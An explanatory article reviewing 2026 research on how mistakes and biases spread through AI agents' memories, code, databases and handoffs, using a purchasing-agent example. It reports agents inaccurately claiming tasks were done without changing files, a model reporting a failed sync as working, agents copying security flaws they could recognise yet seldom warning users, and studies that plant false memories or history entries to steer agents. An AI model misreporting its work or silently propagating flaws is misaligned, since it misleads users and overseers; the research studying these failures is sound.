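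Real tools have settings like this too. The researchers scanned 6,062 public tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software, and flagged 608 as vulnerable. Memories tuned against a sample of these tools produced a shift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one case, memories of a relaxed attitude to risk changed a code project from private to public, even though US health-privacy rules applied to it. The tool accepts both values, so a check of the call's format would pass either.

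### Acting on the wrong record

Many tool calls must also name a target, such as an account, a document or a meeting. Binding is the step that connects a phrase like "that account" to one particular record. In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested whether agents keep bindings correct across several steps. They wrote 200 short office workflows and ran them on eight models.

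One workflow involves two customer accounts, Northwind Global, owned by Dana, and Northwind Labs, owned by Sam. The user asks the agent to open the Northwind Global account, add a note to it, update its renewal date and email the account's owner. Only the first instruction names the account. If the agent opens Labs by mistake, it adds the note to the wrong account, changes the wrong renewal date and emails Sam instead of Dana. The last step gives no sign of a mistake, because Sam owns the account the agent has open.

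The researchers distinguish two failures. In binding drift, the agent starts with the right record and later acts on a wrong one. In the other, the agent binds to the wrong record at the start and carries the mistake into later steps. They count the two in separate groups of workflows, so a safeguard that reduces one failure can't hide an increase in the other.

Without interference, the agents drifted in 18% of the workflows they had begun correctly. In workflows with at least three scored actions, the share of actions on a wrong record rose from 3% in the first two actions to 28% in the third. An entity lock, which stores the first record the agent chooses and supplies it to every later step, eliminated this drift.

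The models seldom chose the wrong record at the start, so the researchers introduced the mistake themselves. Before the first step, they added an entry to the agent's history in which it had already identified the wrong record as the correct one. They excluded the 40 workflows that were ambiguous by design, which left 1,280 runs for each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Wrong actions | Questions judged unnecessary | Successful workflows |
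|---|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | 743 | 29.2% |
| Entity lock | 2,746 | 1,040 | 0% |
| Second call to the same model | 261 | 2,044 | 26.5% |
| Second call to a small model | 189 | 2,056 | 25.2% |

The lock tripled the number of wrong actions. Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that the test partly guaranteed this result, because they set the lock to the wrong record in advance. The system prompt also told the agents not to switch records silently. The size of the increase is more informative. It ranged from a factor of 1.8 for Amazon's Nova Micro to 8.5 for Claude Opus 4.5, which made 52 wrong actions when only the history contained the mistake and 442 when the lock repeated it.

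Before each action, the second call gave a model only the original description of the record and the list of possible matches. If the model's answer differed from the agent's choice, the system used the model's answer. With Nova Micro as the model, wrong actions fell by 79%, from 907 to 189. With a checker that was given the correct record, 180 wrong actions remained.

With the planted false entry in its history, Nova Micro made 208 wrong actions as an agent. When a second call to the same model checked each action without that history, only one wrong action remained. The check helped because the model could identify the right record when the false entry wasn't there to mislead it.

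The second call did not increase the number of successful workflows. Agents asked the user for clarification far more often, and the researchers counted most of these questions as failures to act. They acknowledge this may be too harsh, since asking is reasonable when the history contradicts the request. An unnecessary question also does less harm than an email to the wrong customer.

### Why consistency and correctness come apart

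A lock makes each step agree with the one before it, but it can't detect an error in the first step. Its value therefore depends on how often the agent starts with the wrong record.

Let w be the probability that the first binding is wrong. After a correct start, an agent without a lock picks a wrong record at each later step with probability d. After a wrong start, it acts on a wrong record with probability r. If a lock always preserves the first choice, the expected numbers of wrong actions over K later steps are

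without a lock: K[(1 − w)d + wr]

with a lock: Kw.

The lock helps when w(1 − r) is smaller than (1 − w)d, that is, when it adds fewer wrong actions by blocking corrections than it removes by preventing drift. With illustrative values of d = 0.1 and r = 1/3, a lock reduces the expected number of wrong actions per 100 later steps from about 11 to 5 if 5% of first bindings are wrong, but raises it from 17 to 30 if 30% are wrong. The expected number is the same with or without a lock when about 13% of first bindings are wrong.

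A lock also concentrates the errors in a few workflows. With w at 5%, 19 workflows in 20 have no wrong actions, and every action in the remaining one is wrong. Comparing the steps of that workflow with each other would not reveal the errors, because the steps are all consistent.

Storing information between steps can still be useful. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes an agent that keeps the facts it has observed in a separate ledger and includes them in each prompt. Before any action that would change the outside world, the system checks the ledger and blocks the action if it would break the company's policy. Across four areas of customer service, this made agents more likely to complete a task in every one of several attempts. But if a ledger entry is false, the policy check can approve the wrong action.

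Wu and colleagues found the same limit in a monitor that watched for changes in the data. It raised an alarm whenever a share's risk score differed between one turn and the next. Suppose each turn has an independent probability p of contamination. The scores then change when exactly one of two neighbouring turns is contaminated, which has probability

2p(1 − p).

The formula gives its highest value, one half, when half of the turns are contaminated, and the monitor raised an alarm in 56% of turns in that condition. When every turn was contaminated, the formula gives zero, and the monitor raised no alarms. The false scores were the same each time.

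The second call in Babu and Indukuri's experiment avoided this problem because the planted mistake was in the history, which the call did not include. The original request and the list of records were both sound. Leaving out the history offers less protection when the mistake is in the data that the second call reads. In the purchasing example, a new call to choose a supplier from the table would still read "high risk" beside A's name.

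## How code changes carry a bias

A program repeats any bias built into it every time it runs. In the purchasing example, the changed script keeps sending orders to supplier B first even if someone later deletes the note about supplier A. The bias can also spread to new code, because a coding agent often searches a project's files for similar work to follow. An agent writing a reorder script for a second factory may find the first script and copy its order of suppliers. A third agent would then find two scripts that put supplier B first.

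The bias can sit in a single condition. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, asked four models to complete decision functions, such as one that returns whether a person is suitable to be a journalist. One generated function accepted anyone who had studied journalism, unless the person was transgender. The task description was neutral, so this condition did not come from a slanted instruction. To detect such conditions, the researchers ran each function on people who differed only in a protected attribute. If p and p′ are two values of that attribute and n stands for everything else about the person, fair code satisfies

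f(n, p) = f(n, p′).

A similar test would work on the reorder script. Someone could feed it made-up records in which A always delivers on time and B never does. If the script still puts B first, its ranking depends on the name and not on the deliveries.

### Existing flaws as patterns

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tests whether agents copy security flaws from code they find. Its two experiments keep the task the same and vary only the security of related code.

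In the first, agents wrote web applications. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications, each in four programming frameworks. The project already contained up to five finished applications, called neighbours here, which the new one did not depend on. Each neighbour shared at least one potential type of flaw with the new application, such as SQL injection, in which a user's input can run as a database command. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of every neighbour, and both versions worked correctly. They also ran the tasks with no neighbours. An attempt succeeded only if the new application passed every functionality test and withstood every prepared attack.

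The other experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a piece of code at the site of a known memory-safety flaw, where a program could read or write outside the memory reserved for it. Agents had to write the missing piece from a short description that did not mention the flaw. The two tasks in each pair differed in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safeguard. An attempt succeeded if the project built and an input known to trigger the flaw did not crash it. The researchers confirmed that the original flawed code crashed in both versions of the project and that the official fix worked in both.

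The table gives differences in success rate, in percentage points. The web experiment used three models, and the C and C++ experiment used five.

| Comparison | Average difference | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Web: insecure neighbours minus none | −3.4 | −4.5 to −2.1 |
| Web: secure neighbours minus none | +4.4 | +1.4 to +9.0 |
| Web: secure minus insecure neighbours | +7.8 | up to +12.5 |
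| C and C++: secure minus insecure related code | +35.4 | +25.0 to +49.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap in both experiments. On the C and C++ tasks, it succeeded in 91 of 100 attempts when the related code was secure and in 42 of 100 when that code was insecure.

Two of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at one task show how this happens. The task came from OpenSC, a project for working with smart cards, and involved adding a two-byte identifier to the end of a file path. The path has a maximum length, so the program must check that there is room before it writes. A neighbouring file for another type of card contained nearly identical code, and the agent copied the relevant block from it in both attempts. In one attempt, the block included the length check and the agent's code was secure. In the other, the researchers had left the check out, so the agent's code lacked it too and the test input crashed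 the program. The agent was copying even in the secure attempt, where it announced that it was applying "that block verbatim".

Agents mostly copied flaws that were relevant to their task. When the neighbouring web applications had only security flaws that could not affect the new application, its security changed little and in no consistent direction. This suggests that the agents reused particular patterns rather than just becoming less careful around poor code.

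### Why the two settings differ

The 3.4-point and 35.4-point figures use different baselines. The first compares insecure neighbours with no neighbours, while the second compares insecure related code with secure related code. The insecure-versus-secure difference for web applications is 7.8 points, so the gap in C and C++ is still more than four times as large.

Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because agents had to use the surrounding code to complete the C and C++ tasks, whereas they could write a web application without opening the neighbouring code. But the experiments also differed in how tasks were chosen and scored, and the study does not separate these possible explanations. The researchers chose C and C++ tasks that each had a close match elsewhere in the project, so an agent could sometimes copy the match almost line for line. A web application had to pass many tests, and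 one that failed for an unrelated reason would fail with either kind of neighbouring code, which hides any effect of that code. A C or C++ attempt only had to build and withstand one attack, aimed at the safeguard the researchers had varied.

The C and C++ results also can't show how much of the 35 points is harm from insecure code and how much is help from secure code, because the tasks could not run without their surrounding code and so had no neutral condition for comparison. In the web experiment, secure neighbouring code helped slightly more than insecure neighbouring code hurt.

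### Prompts, recognition and accumulation

Telling agents to follow the style of the existing code made them copy more of both its good and bad practices. GLM 5.3's loss from insecure web neighbours doubled to 9.0 points, and the gaps in C and C++ widened to between 39 and 55 points. A request for consistent code, which many developers would consider harmless, can therefore strengthen this effect.

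Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the C and C++ gap for every model. But in the web experiment, agents given this warning also benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style. Sun and colleagues infer that the warning makes agents rely less on existing code in general and does not help them tell sound patterns from flawed ones.

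A general reminder to follow good security practice raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the C and C++ tasks from 42% to 68% when the related code was insecure, and from 91% to 100% when it was secure. With either the warning or the reminder, success rates across the five models were still 11 to 32 points lower with insecure related code than with secure code.

The agents often had enough knowledge to avoid the flaw. After GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra wrote flawed C and C++ code, the researchers asked each agent whether its code contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. In a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of cases it said it had followed other code with a similar flaw. Agents seldom raised the problem unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about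 the flaw in 11.8% of its flawed implementations, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The researchers put the question only to agents that had written flawed code, so the 69.9% figure has no matching false-alarm rate. An agent that suspected this kind of bug everywhere would also score well. The paired tasks are stronger evidence of what caused the agents' choices than the agents' explanations, because the tasks show the influence of existing code without relying on self-reports.

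Sun and colleagues warn that each copied flaw can become a template for the next change, so that a project's security steadily declines. They tested only one step, but a simple calculation shows what their figures might imply. Suppose every new piece of code has only the previous piece as its model. Let a be the probability of a flaw after a sound piece and b the probability after a flawed one. In the long run, the share x of flawed pieces satisfies x = a(1 − x) + bx, so

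x = a / (1 − (b − a)).

If every failed attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol counts as a flaw, a is 0.09 and b is 0.58, which gives a flaw rate of about 18%. Copying would double the rate of flaws, but the flaw would not spread to every piece of code, because some new pieces would drop it even when the code they were based on contained it. The true figure could be much lower, since the researchers chose places where this kind of flaw was known to occur. It could also be higher, because agents see more than one example at a time. In the web experiment, five insecure neighbours did more harm than one when the prompt told agents to follow the existing style.

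### Unfinished work that looks finished

An agent can also inherit an earlier attempt at its own task. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when that attempt looks complete but isn't. They ran agents based on three open-weight models on tasks from two benchmarks: DeepSWE, which consists of long programming tasks, and Terminal-Bench, in which an agent operates a whole machine through text commands. They kept attempts that the agent had declared complete but that failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Two people reviewed each case to exclude incoherent attempts and tasks whose tests did not match the request.

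This produced 198 starting states, 165 of them from DeepSWE. A new agent received one of these states and the original request, with no indication that the earlier attempt had failed. The researchers compared its results with those of the same agent starting the same task from clean files.

Success fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench, even though the median inherited state on DeepSWE already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. The table gives the DeepSWE results in percent. Its last two columns cover only failed runs that began with inherited work.

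| Agent | Success, clean start | Success, inherited start | Same tests failing at the end | Inherited lines kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 | 78.9 | 95.7 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 | 76.8 | 97.2 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 | 88.2 | 98.6 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 | 58.9 | 91.1 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 | 72.0 | 86.4 |

In 58.9% to 88.2% of failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The agents could usually write code that passed those tests. They passed 72.8% to 88.4% of the tests that the inherited work failed when they started from clean files, but only 14.4% to 47.7% when they started from the inherited work.

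Li and colleagues call this pattern acceptance bias. The agent decides what is left to do by looking at the inherited work, without checking that work against the request. In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited an encryption feature that failed 11 hidden tests. It looked through the earlier changes and ran the project's own tests for that part of the code, which all passed. After 43 steps, it submitted the work without changing any files and reported, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." The reference solution changed a file that the earlier agent had not changed. When Gemini-3.8-Flash started the same task from clean files, it changed that file and passed all 11 tests.

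The coding agent had the request in its context from the start and could have compared the code with it point by point, whereas the purchasing agent could not have learned supplier B's record from the note about supplier A. But the coherent code and passing tests made the work seem finished.

The repeated test failures are stronger evidence for acceptance bias than the other findings, because the same agents could usually avoid these failures when they started afresh. Agents also kept most of the inherited lines, but this was often sensible given how many tests already passed. Li and colleagues also looked at files that the reference solution changed and the earlier agent had not. Agents changed at least one such file in 40.5% to 47.9% of clean runs but in only 6.7% to 15.0% of runs with inherited work, although they often opened these files. This difference suggests acceptance bias, but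 the earlier agent may have chosen a design that made some of those changes unnecessary.

In 11 of 30 sampled failed runs, GPT-6-Sol identified the defect in the inherited work and tried to repair it, compared with at most 2 of 30 for each of the three other agents examined in this way. Its success rate on DeepSWE still fell by 32 points. None of the agents on DeepSWE chose to discard the earlier work entirely.

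Every inherited state in this benchmark was deliberately wrong, so the results don't show how often real handovers go wrong or how much time agents save by accepting sound work. If most inherited work were complete, accepting it would usually be right, and the mistake would be accepting it without checking.

### Later tasks built on earlier changes

In ordinary maintenance, an agent inherits code from a previous task more often than it inherits a failed attempt at the current one. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, measured how inherited code affects later work, using another kind of paired run. They built 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the history of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from their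 own.

Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes. In one sequence, an agent wrote faulty code for splitting a text into lines. The agent solved the next task when it started from the developers' code, but it reused the faulty logic and failed when it started from its own.

The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting points already failed some of those tests, and only 1.9% of the tasks built on them ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, agents did about as well as they did with the developers' code. The estimated difference was 2.7 points in favour of the agents' code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). The gap therefore came mainly from particular unrepaired mistakes, not from agent-written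 code being a worse foundation in general. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) similarly reports that agents complete 95% of single requests but only 51% in chains where later requests build on missed mistakes.

Many of these mistakes are omissions. *ChainSWE* (2026), a test in which agents fix several bugs in sequence, traced later failures to earlier fixes that had changed too much or too little. Among failures traced to a single shared file, fixes that changed too little clearly outnumbered those that changed too much. In the most common type of later failure, around 40% of the total, the agent's next change broke something that had worked before. A failing test can therefore point to the latest change even though the fault began in an earlier one.

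Pan and colleagues' reassuring result applies to behaviour that the tests cover. In Sun and colleagues' web experiment, every insecure neighbouring application passed all its functionality tests, yet agents that worked beside these applications wrote less secure code.

### Flaws that begin in the plan

A flaw can also enter before an agent writes any code. Some systems divide the work among model-driven roles, such as a planner that breaks the request into steps, an engineer that writes the code and a reviewer that approves it. The plan then becomes part of the engineer's context, and anything it leaves out is easy to overlook later.

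In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws that survive this process. They ran seven agent systems on 150 Python tasks that required secure code, which gave 1,030 usable runs. Automated security checks flagged 252 results that had passed the syntax and functionality checks. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 170 as silent failures, in which the code appeared to work but contained a security weakness.

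In one task, the program had to return a file that the user named. The planner divided this into reading the file and formatting the response, but did not say that users must stay inside a safe folder. The engineer followed the plan and joined the user's text to the folder's path, so a user who typed "../" in front of a file name could read files elsewhere on the machine. The reviewer checked that the requested functions were present and approved the code.

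Everything in that plan was true, and the engineer carried out each step as written. The plan was biased because it listed what the program had to do but left out what it had to prevent. A test with an ordinary file name would pass despite this omission.

The researchers found that an omission in the plan passed through the later roles in 31 of the 115 silent failures from systems with several roles. In another 56, the weakness began in the design, which had left something out in 29 cases and added a new weakness in 27. Across all the systems, the most common single fault, with 42 cases, was an insecure command that the agent kept from the code it had received. One agent that was asked to make such code secure added a length check and renamed some variables but left in place the call that let an attacker run commands.

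The same weakness often appeared in several systems. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven systems produced the same type of silent failure, and these cases made up 107 of the 170 silent failures. All seven ran on GPT-4o-mini and worked from the same task material, so the study can't separate the model's influence from that of the tasks. It does show that changing how roles were arranged did not make the failures independent.

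GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and newer ones may omit fewer requirements. The researchers also chose many tasks to explore particular kinds of failure, so 170 in 1,030 is not an estimate of how often agents fail in practice. They identified the source of each flaw by reading the run records. They did not add the missing requirement to the plan and rerun the system, which would have tested whether the omission caused the flaw.

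Rabbi and colleagues offer some evidence that early decisions matter. In their experiments with several roles, social bias in the code fell when the early roles correctly defined what the code should and should not consider. Giving every role a fairness instruction led to worse results than giving none, perhaps because no single role was responsible for fairness. The researchers' own system first lists the facts a decision needs and rules out all others, then checks the finished code against that list and corrects any violations. This reduced bias by 65.1% compared with a single agent writing the code.

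For the reorder script, such a list might allow price, stock and the rate of late deliveries, which would exclude a rule that simply names supplier B. But if the agent writing the list has read the note about supplier A, it may also allow "known reliability problems". The script could then follow the list exactly and still put B first.

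## How databases, memory and summaries carry a bias

The purchasing agent records its weak opinion of supplier A as "high risk" in the supplier table. The table has no column for the note or the query behind that rating, so the second agent sees it in the same place and format as an assessment that took someone a month.

*Belief Memory* (2026) describes this loss in terms of probability. The evidence might support a 67% chance that A is worse than B, but most memory systems store only the leading conclusion. A later agent that reads "high risk" can't recover the 67%, and would need new evidence to find out how uncertain the first agent should have been.

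### How a remark becomes a fact

Many agents use memory software that reads conversations and documents and stores facts from them. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A model extracts short observations, the software searches its stored facts for related ones, and the model then decides whether to create, update or reinforce a fact.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested how memory software records a tentative remark. Under all five phrasings of a casual mention of Alice's promotion, mem0 and LangMem turned it into a flat statement that she was an administrator. A store that kept each message word for word preserved the remark's uncertainty.

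To find out which part of the change mattered, Kwon put different versions of the claim directly into the prompt of an agent that controlled access to a system. Alice's real clearance was "viewer", the lower level. The table shows the percentage of requests that the agent wrongly granted.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
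|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Same claim, credited to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Same claim, credited to a "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Rumour has it that Alice is an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests, so it is not a separate measurement of each model. How certain the claim sounded had a large effect, while its stated source had almost none. Some expressions of doubt didn't always work, since four of the models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like the flat statement.

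Tagging mem0's record "unverified" lowered wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. Telling the agent to distrust its memory stopped nearly all wrong decisions, but the agent then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. Kwon got better results by telling the extracting model to preserve the speaker's doubt. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements the speaker had made confidently.

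A remark that was once true can have the same effect. In another test, Alice really had been an administrator but lost the role in a session that the memory software did not process. Both products kept the old fact without indicating its age, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. These figures come from four constructed sessions with four requests each.

Kwon designed the main scenarios so that the agent had only the memory to decide from. When the agent could also consult a directory with Alice's correct clearance, none of the three models tested wrongly granted access. This helps explain why corrupted memory had only a small average effect in Wu and colleagues' financial-advice experiment, where the agent also received accurate market data. A stored judgement is most dangerous when the context contains no other relevant information, as when the second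 purchasing agent reads only the supplier table.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 failures by agents with memory on ordinary tasks they had solved three times out of three without it. A model acting as judge traced 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 20% of the failures, the item was wrong. In others, the item was valid but the agent misused it or applied it outside its scope.

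An item can also be wrong even when all the facts behind it are correct. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that a model may combine several supported facts into a stronger claim that the history does not establish. For example, an agent might combine "A delivered late 40 times" with "A supplies the brake parts" and store "A's delays threaten brake production".

### Counting one source twice

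Suppose the second purchasing agent finds both the flag and the original note. They agree, so it takes them as two sources. For any claim about supplier A, the probability of finding both is

P(note and flag | claim) = P(note | claim) × P(flag | note, claim).

After reading the note, the first agent would have written the flag whether or not A was worse than B. The last factor is therefore the same in both cases and cancels out of the odds, which stay at the 2 to 1 that the note alone justified. An agent that counts the flag as separate evidence gets 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

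The second agent may then record that it avoided A because of the risk, which gives a third agent one more entry to count. An agent that counts k entries, all of which come from the note, mistakenly arrives at odds of 2ᵏ to 1. Seven such entries would make it more than 99% sure, although nobody has learned anything new about A.

The design of memory software can cause this mistake. In the design that *Beyond Downstream QA* tested, the software adds each new observation to the list of observations that support the related fact. If the second agent's report repeats the flag, the software could count the report as support for the flag. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that agents relying only on a shared memory almost always repeated a false belief when nothing in the memory contested it.

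Counting all related entries as one can also be wrong. If the first agent had compared both suppliers' late rates before writing the flag, the flag would contain some information the note lacked. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested how well models handle such partial overlap. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no answer and three reports from each of two sources. Every report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly the errors of one source's reports were correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), and gave the models the exact figures.

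The next table compares the weight that three agreeing reports from one source should carry with the weight Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them, both expressed as an equivalent number of independent reports.

| Correlation of errors | Correct weight | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

In the last row, the three reports are copies of each other. Starting from even odds, they justify a probability of 65%, but a weight of 2.91 produces 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.01 of the correct weight at both intermediate levels. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake and gave the agreeing reports less weight than a single report.

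Shao and colleagues also told the models to use only the first report from each source. This improved Haiku's answers when the reports were copies but made them worse when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, which moved them away from their previously correct answers when the reports were independent.

The strongest models can therefore avoid double counting when someone tells them exactly how the reports are related, but a supplier table doesn't include that information. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models on false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three identical copies. Gemini Pro accepted 11% after one report, 59% after three identical copies, and 100% after three reports with different wordings. The purchasing agent's flag, script and email likewise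 express one opinion in three forms.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models checking medical claims gave too much weight to multiple reports of one clinical trial, even when they could recognise in a separate test that the reports came from the same trial.

### One user's rule in another user's answer

A stored entry can be right for the user who prompted it but wrong for others. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, call the resulting errors unintentional cross-user contamination. In their example, one user of a shared agent asks a question and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent stores the exchange. When another user later asks the same question without that explanation, the agent silently applies the stored meaning instead of the previous calendar year. In April 2026, the agent would therefore cover the period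 since April 2025 rather than January to December 2025.

The researchers wrote 34 conventions of this kind, each reasonable in its original setting. They paired each with up to three related tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, could solve without the convention in its store. They ran each pair three times and counted how often the convention changed the outcome.

The experiment used two kinds of memory. For questions about two collections of hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU, the agent stored earlier questions with the code that answered them and retrieved similar ones as examples. In a simulated Slack workspace, it saw the full history of earlier conversations.

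Some conventions redefined a term, as in the "last year" example. Others changed how the agent processed data. One hospital user wanted "zero" or "nonzero" instead of a count, and when a later user asked how many visits a patient had made, the agent answered "nonzero" instead of 1. A third group changed the agent's procedure, for instance by having it count each patient only once.

Yang and colleagues also tested a safeguard that cleaned each exchange before the agent stored it. A model rewrote the text to remove personal preferences and local definitions, or stored nothing if it couldn't separate them from the rest. The table gives contamination rates in percent, first without this cleaning and then with it.

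| Convention | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a term | 59 → 28 | 89 → 63 | 83 → near 0 |
| Processing of data | 69 → 47 | 67 → 7 | 20 → near 0 |
| Procedure | 44 → 41 | 64 → 50 | 67 → near 0 |
| All | 60 → 41 | 71 → 33 | 57 → 6 |

Cleaning worked well on Slack because the store contained only text. In the hospital stores, cleaning removed the description of a convention but left the code that implemented it. For example, a preference for rounded costs remained as a rounding command, which the agent copied into its next program. Procedures were the hardest to remove because they shaped the whole program, so there was no single line to delete.

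Nearly all the failures on eICU were confident wrong answers. On MIMIC-III, which has more complicated tables, 41% of failures produced no answer, which a user would at least notice.

The researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and chose later tasks where they might seem to apply. The overall rates of 57% to 71% show how easily a convention can spread under those conditions, but they don't measure how often this happens in a workplace. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the study did not test whether newer models are better at recognising when a stored rule does not apply.

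### Summaries and task lists

A summary can present a result the agent only saw as if the agent had confirmed it. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a Claude Code session on 11 July 2026 in which a script sent a series of queries to an outside service. The first two returned results on the screen, but a time limit killed the script before it saved them. When the harness compacted the session, the summary listed both queries as completed, with their results. A new session running a different model, the user and a separate chat assistant all accepted this, although the output file contained no successful results.

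The summary had some basis, since the two results had appeared on the screen. But it omitted the exit code, which would have shown that the script had been interrupted, and so didn't distinguish between displaying a result and saving it to disk.

This account is based on one incident. The paper adds three other failures from the same user over the same two days, including a database synchronisation that had silently failed for twenty days while the model reported that it was working. These show a model accepting unchecked information, but the paper does not trace them to summaries. It also doesn't explain how the output file in the main incident came to hold 11 failed queries if the script stopped before writing its results.

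Agents in long sessions may summarise earlier summaries. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for incorrect claims that survive as an agent repeatedly rewrites its memory. Expressions of doubt may be less likely to survive than the claims themselves. If each rewrite has a 90% chance of keeping the word "unconfirmed", it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten rewrites.

A task list can also mislead an agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a resumed coding agent that found a nearly complete task list and a clean working folder, ticked off the remaining items, and reported success without changing any files. Jarmak observes that the agent's report of "done" matched its context but not the repository. The list, the folder and the story of progress seemed consistent, but this added no evidence that the work was done because all three came from the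 same failed attempt.

This account also rests on one case, which a developer described in the blog post *My AI Agent Said It Was Done. It Hadn't Done Anything*. In Jarmak's version, the first attempt made no changes. But the developer says it did much of the work and never committed it to the project's version history, because the agent had instructions to wait until the tests passed. The system then deleted the working folder when the attempt ended. If the developer is right, the completed items on the list may well have been accurate when the agent ticked them off. They would have become misleading only when the work was deleted, so checking the list as the agent wrote it would not have prevented the error.

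### Why correcting a record doesn't undo its effects

Suppose the manufacturer discovers that the note about supplier A has no basis and deletes it. The flag, the reorder script and the email all remain. Deleting those as well would not cancel the orders already placed with B or reverse the second agent's choice of supplier.

*MemTX* (2026), a design for repairing agent memory, separates these cases. If an agent wrongly concludes that a customer is entitled to a refund, the system can withdraw that conclusion and mark any summaries based on it for rebuilding. It can't take back a refund already paid, so it logs the payment as an irreversible effect. The system repairs only items whose origin it recorded. In the purchasing example, nothing links the flag to the note, so deleting the note would not lead anyone to the flag.

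Databases have long had methods for updating one table when another changes. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) explains why agent memory is harder to repair. The items derived from a faulty record can be of many kinds, an attempted repair can fail its checks, and one corrected item may have to wait for another. It is also hard to tell what an item was derived from, since a model's output doesn't show which parts of its context shaped it.

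Deleting everything that might be affected can also remove information the agent needs. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a customer-support case in which an error arose while the agent was updating a summary. Deleting the memories the agent had retrieved left its answer incomplete, and a full reset erased the history it needed. A selective repair kept the memories that had independent support. But such support can be hard to identify because the sources listed for a valid memory may leave out some of the evidence behind it, as *Memory Is a Derivation* notes.

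Adding a correct entry to an agent's memory may not be enough if the old, misleading entry stays. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an agent using the mem0 memory system answered 70% of questions correctly when it retrieved only the factual evidence, but 36% when it also retrieved a conflicting memory. The two groups contained different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Asking the agent "Are you sure?" tended to strengthen the misleading memory's influence.

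Few systems attempt a full repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found only 27 with any way to roll back a bad record. Methods for reversing effects outside the agent, such as payments, were even rarer.

A stored judgement can also prevent the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it. *Belief Memory* gives the example of an agent that stores "API X failed", stops using that service and so never sees it work again. The reorder script similarly limits the evidence about supplier A by sending its orders to B. If A receives only 20 orders over the next year and delivers them all on time, that record will be weak evidence of its current reliability, because a supplier that is late 5% of the time would still deliver all 20 on time in about 36% of cases.

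## How messages between agents and to people carry a bias

The purchasing agent warns the buyers by email that supplier A is a delivery risk. The buyers can't see the agent's session, so they don't know that the warning began with an unsupported note, that the agent never looked up supplier B, or how sure the agent was. Another agent that received the same text would know no more than they do. A message goes straight to a recipient who will probably act on it, whereas a stored record has an effect only when someone looks it up.

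### What a message leaves out

In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine handoffs, in which one part of a system commits to a decision and passes the result to another part that builds on it. An agent may have considered several tools, queries or conclusions, but its message contains only the one it chose, so a near-tie and a confident choice can produce the same text. The researchers call the resulting failure confidence laundering: a shaky decision arrives as a well-formed command or a fluent answer, and the recipient trusts it too much.

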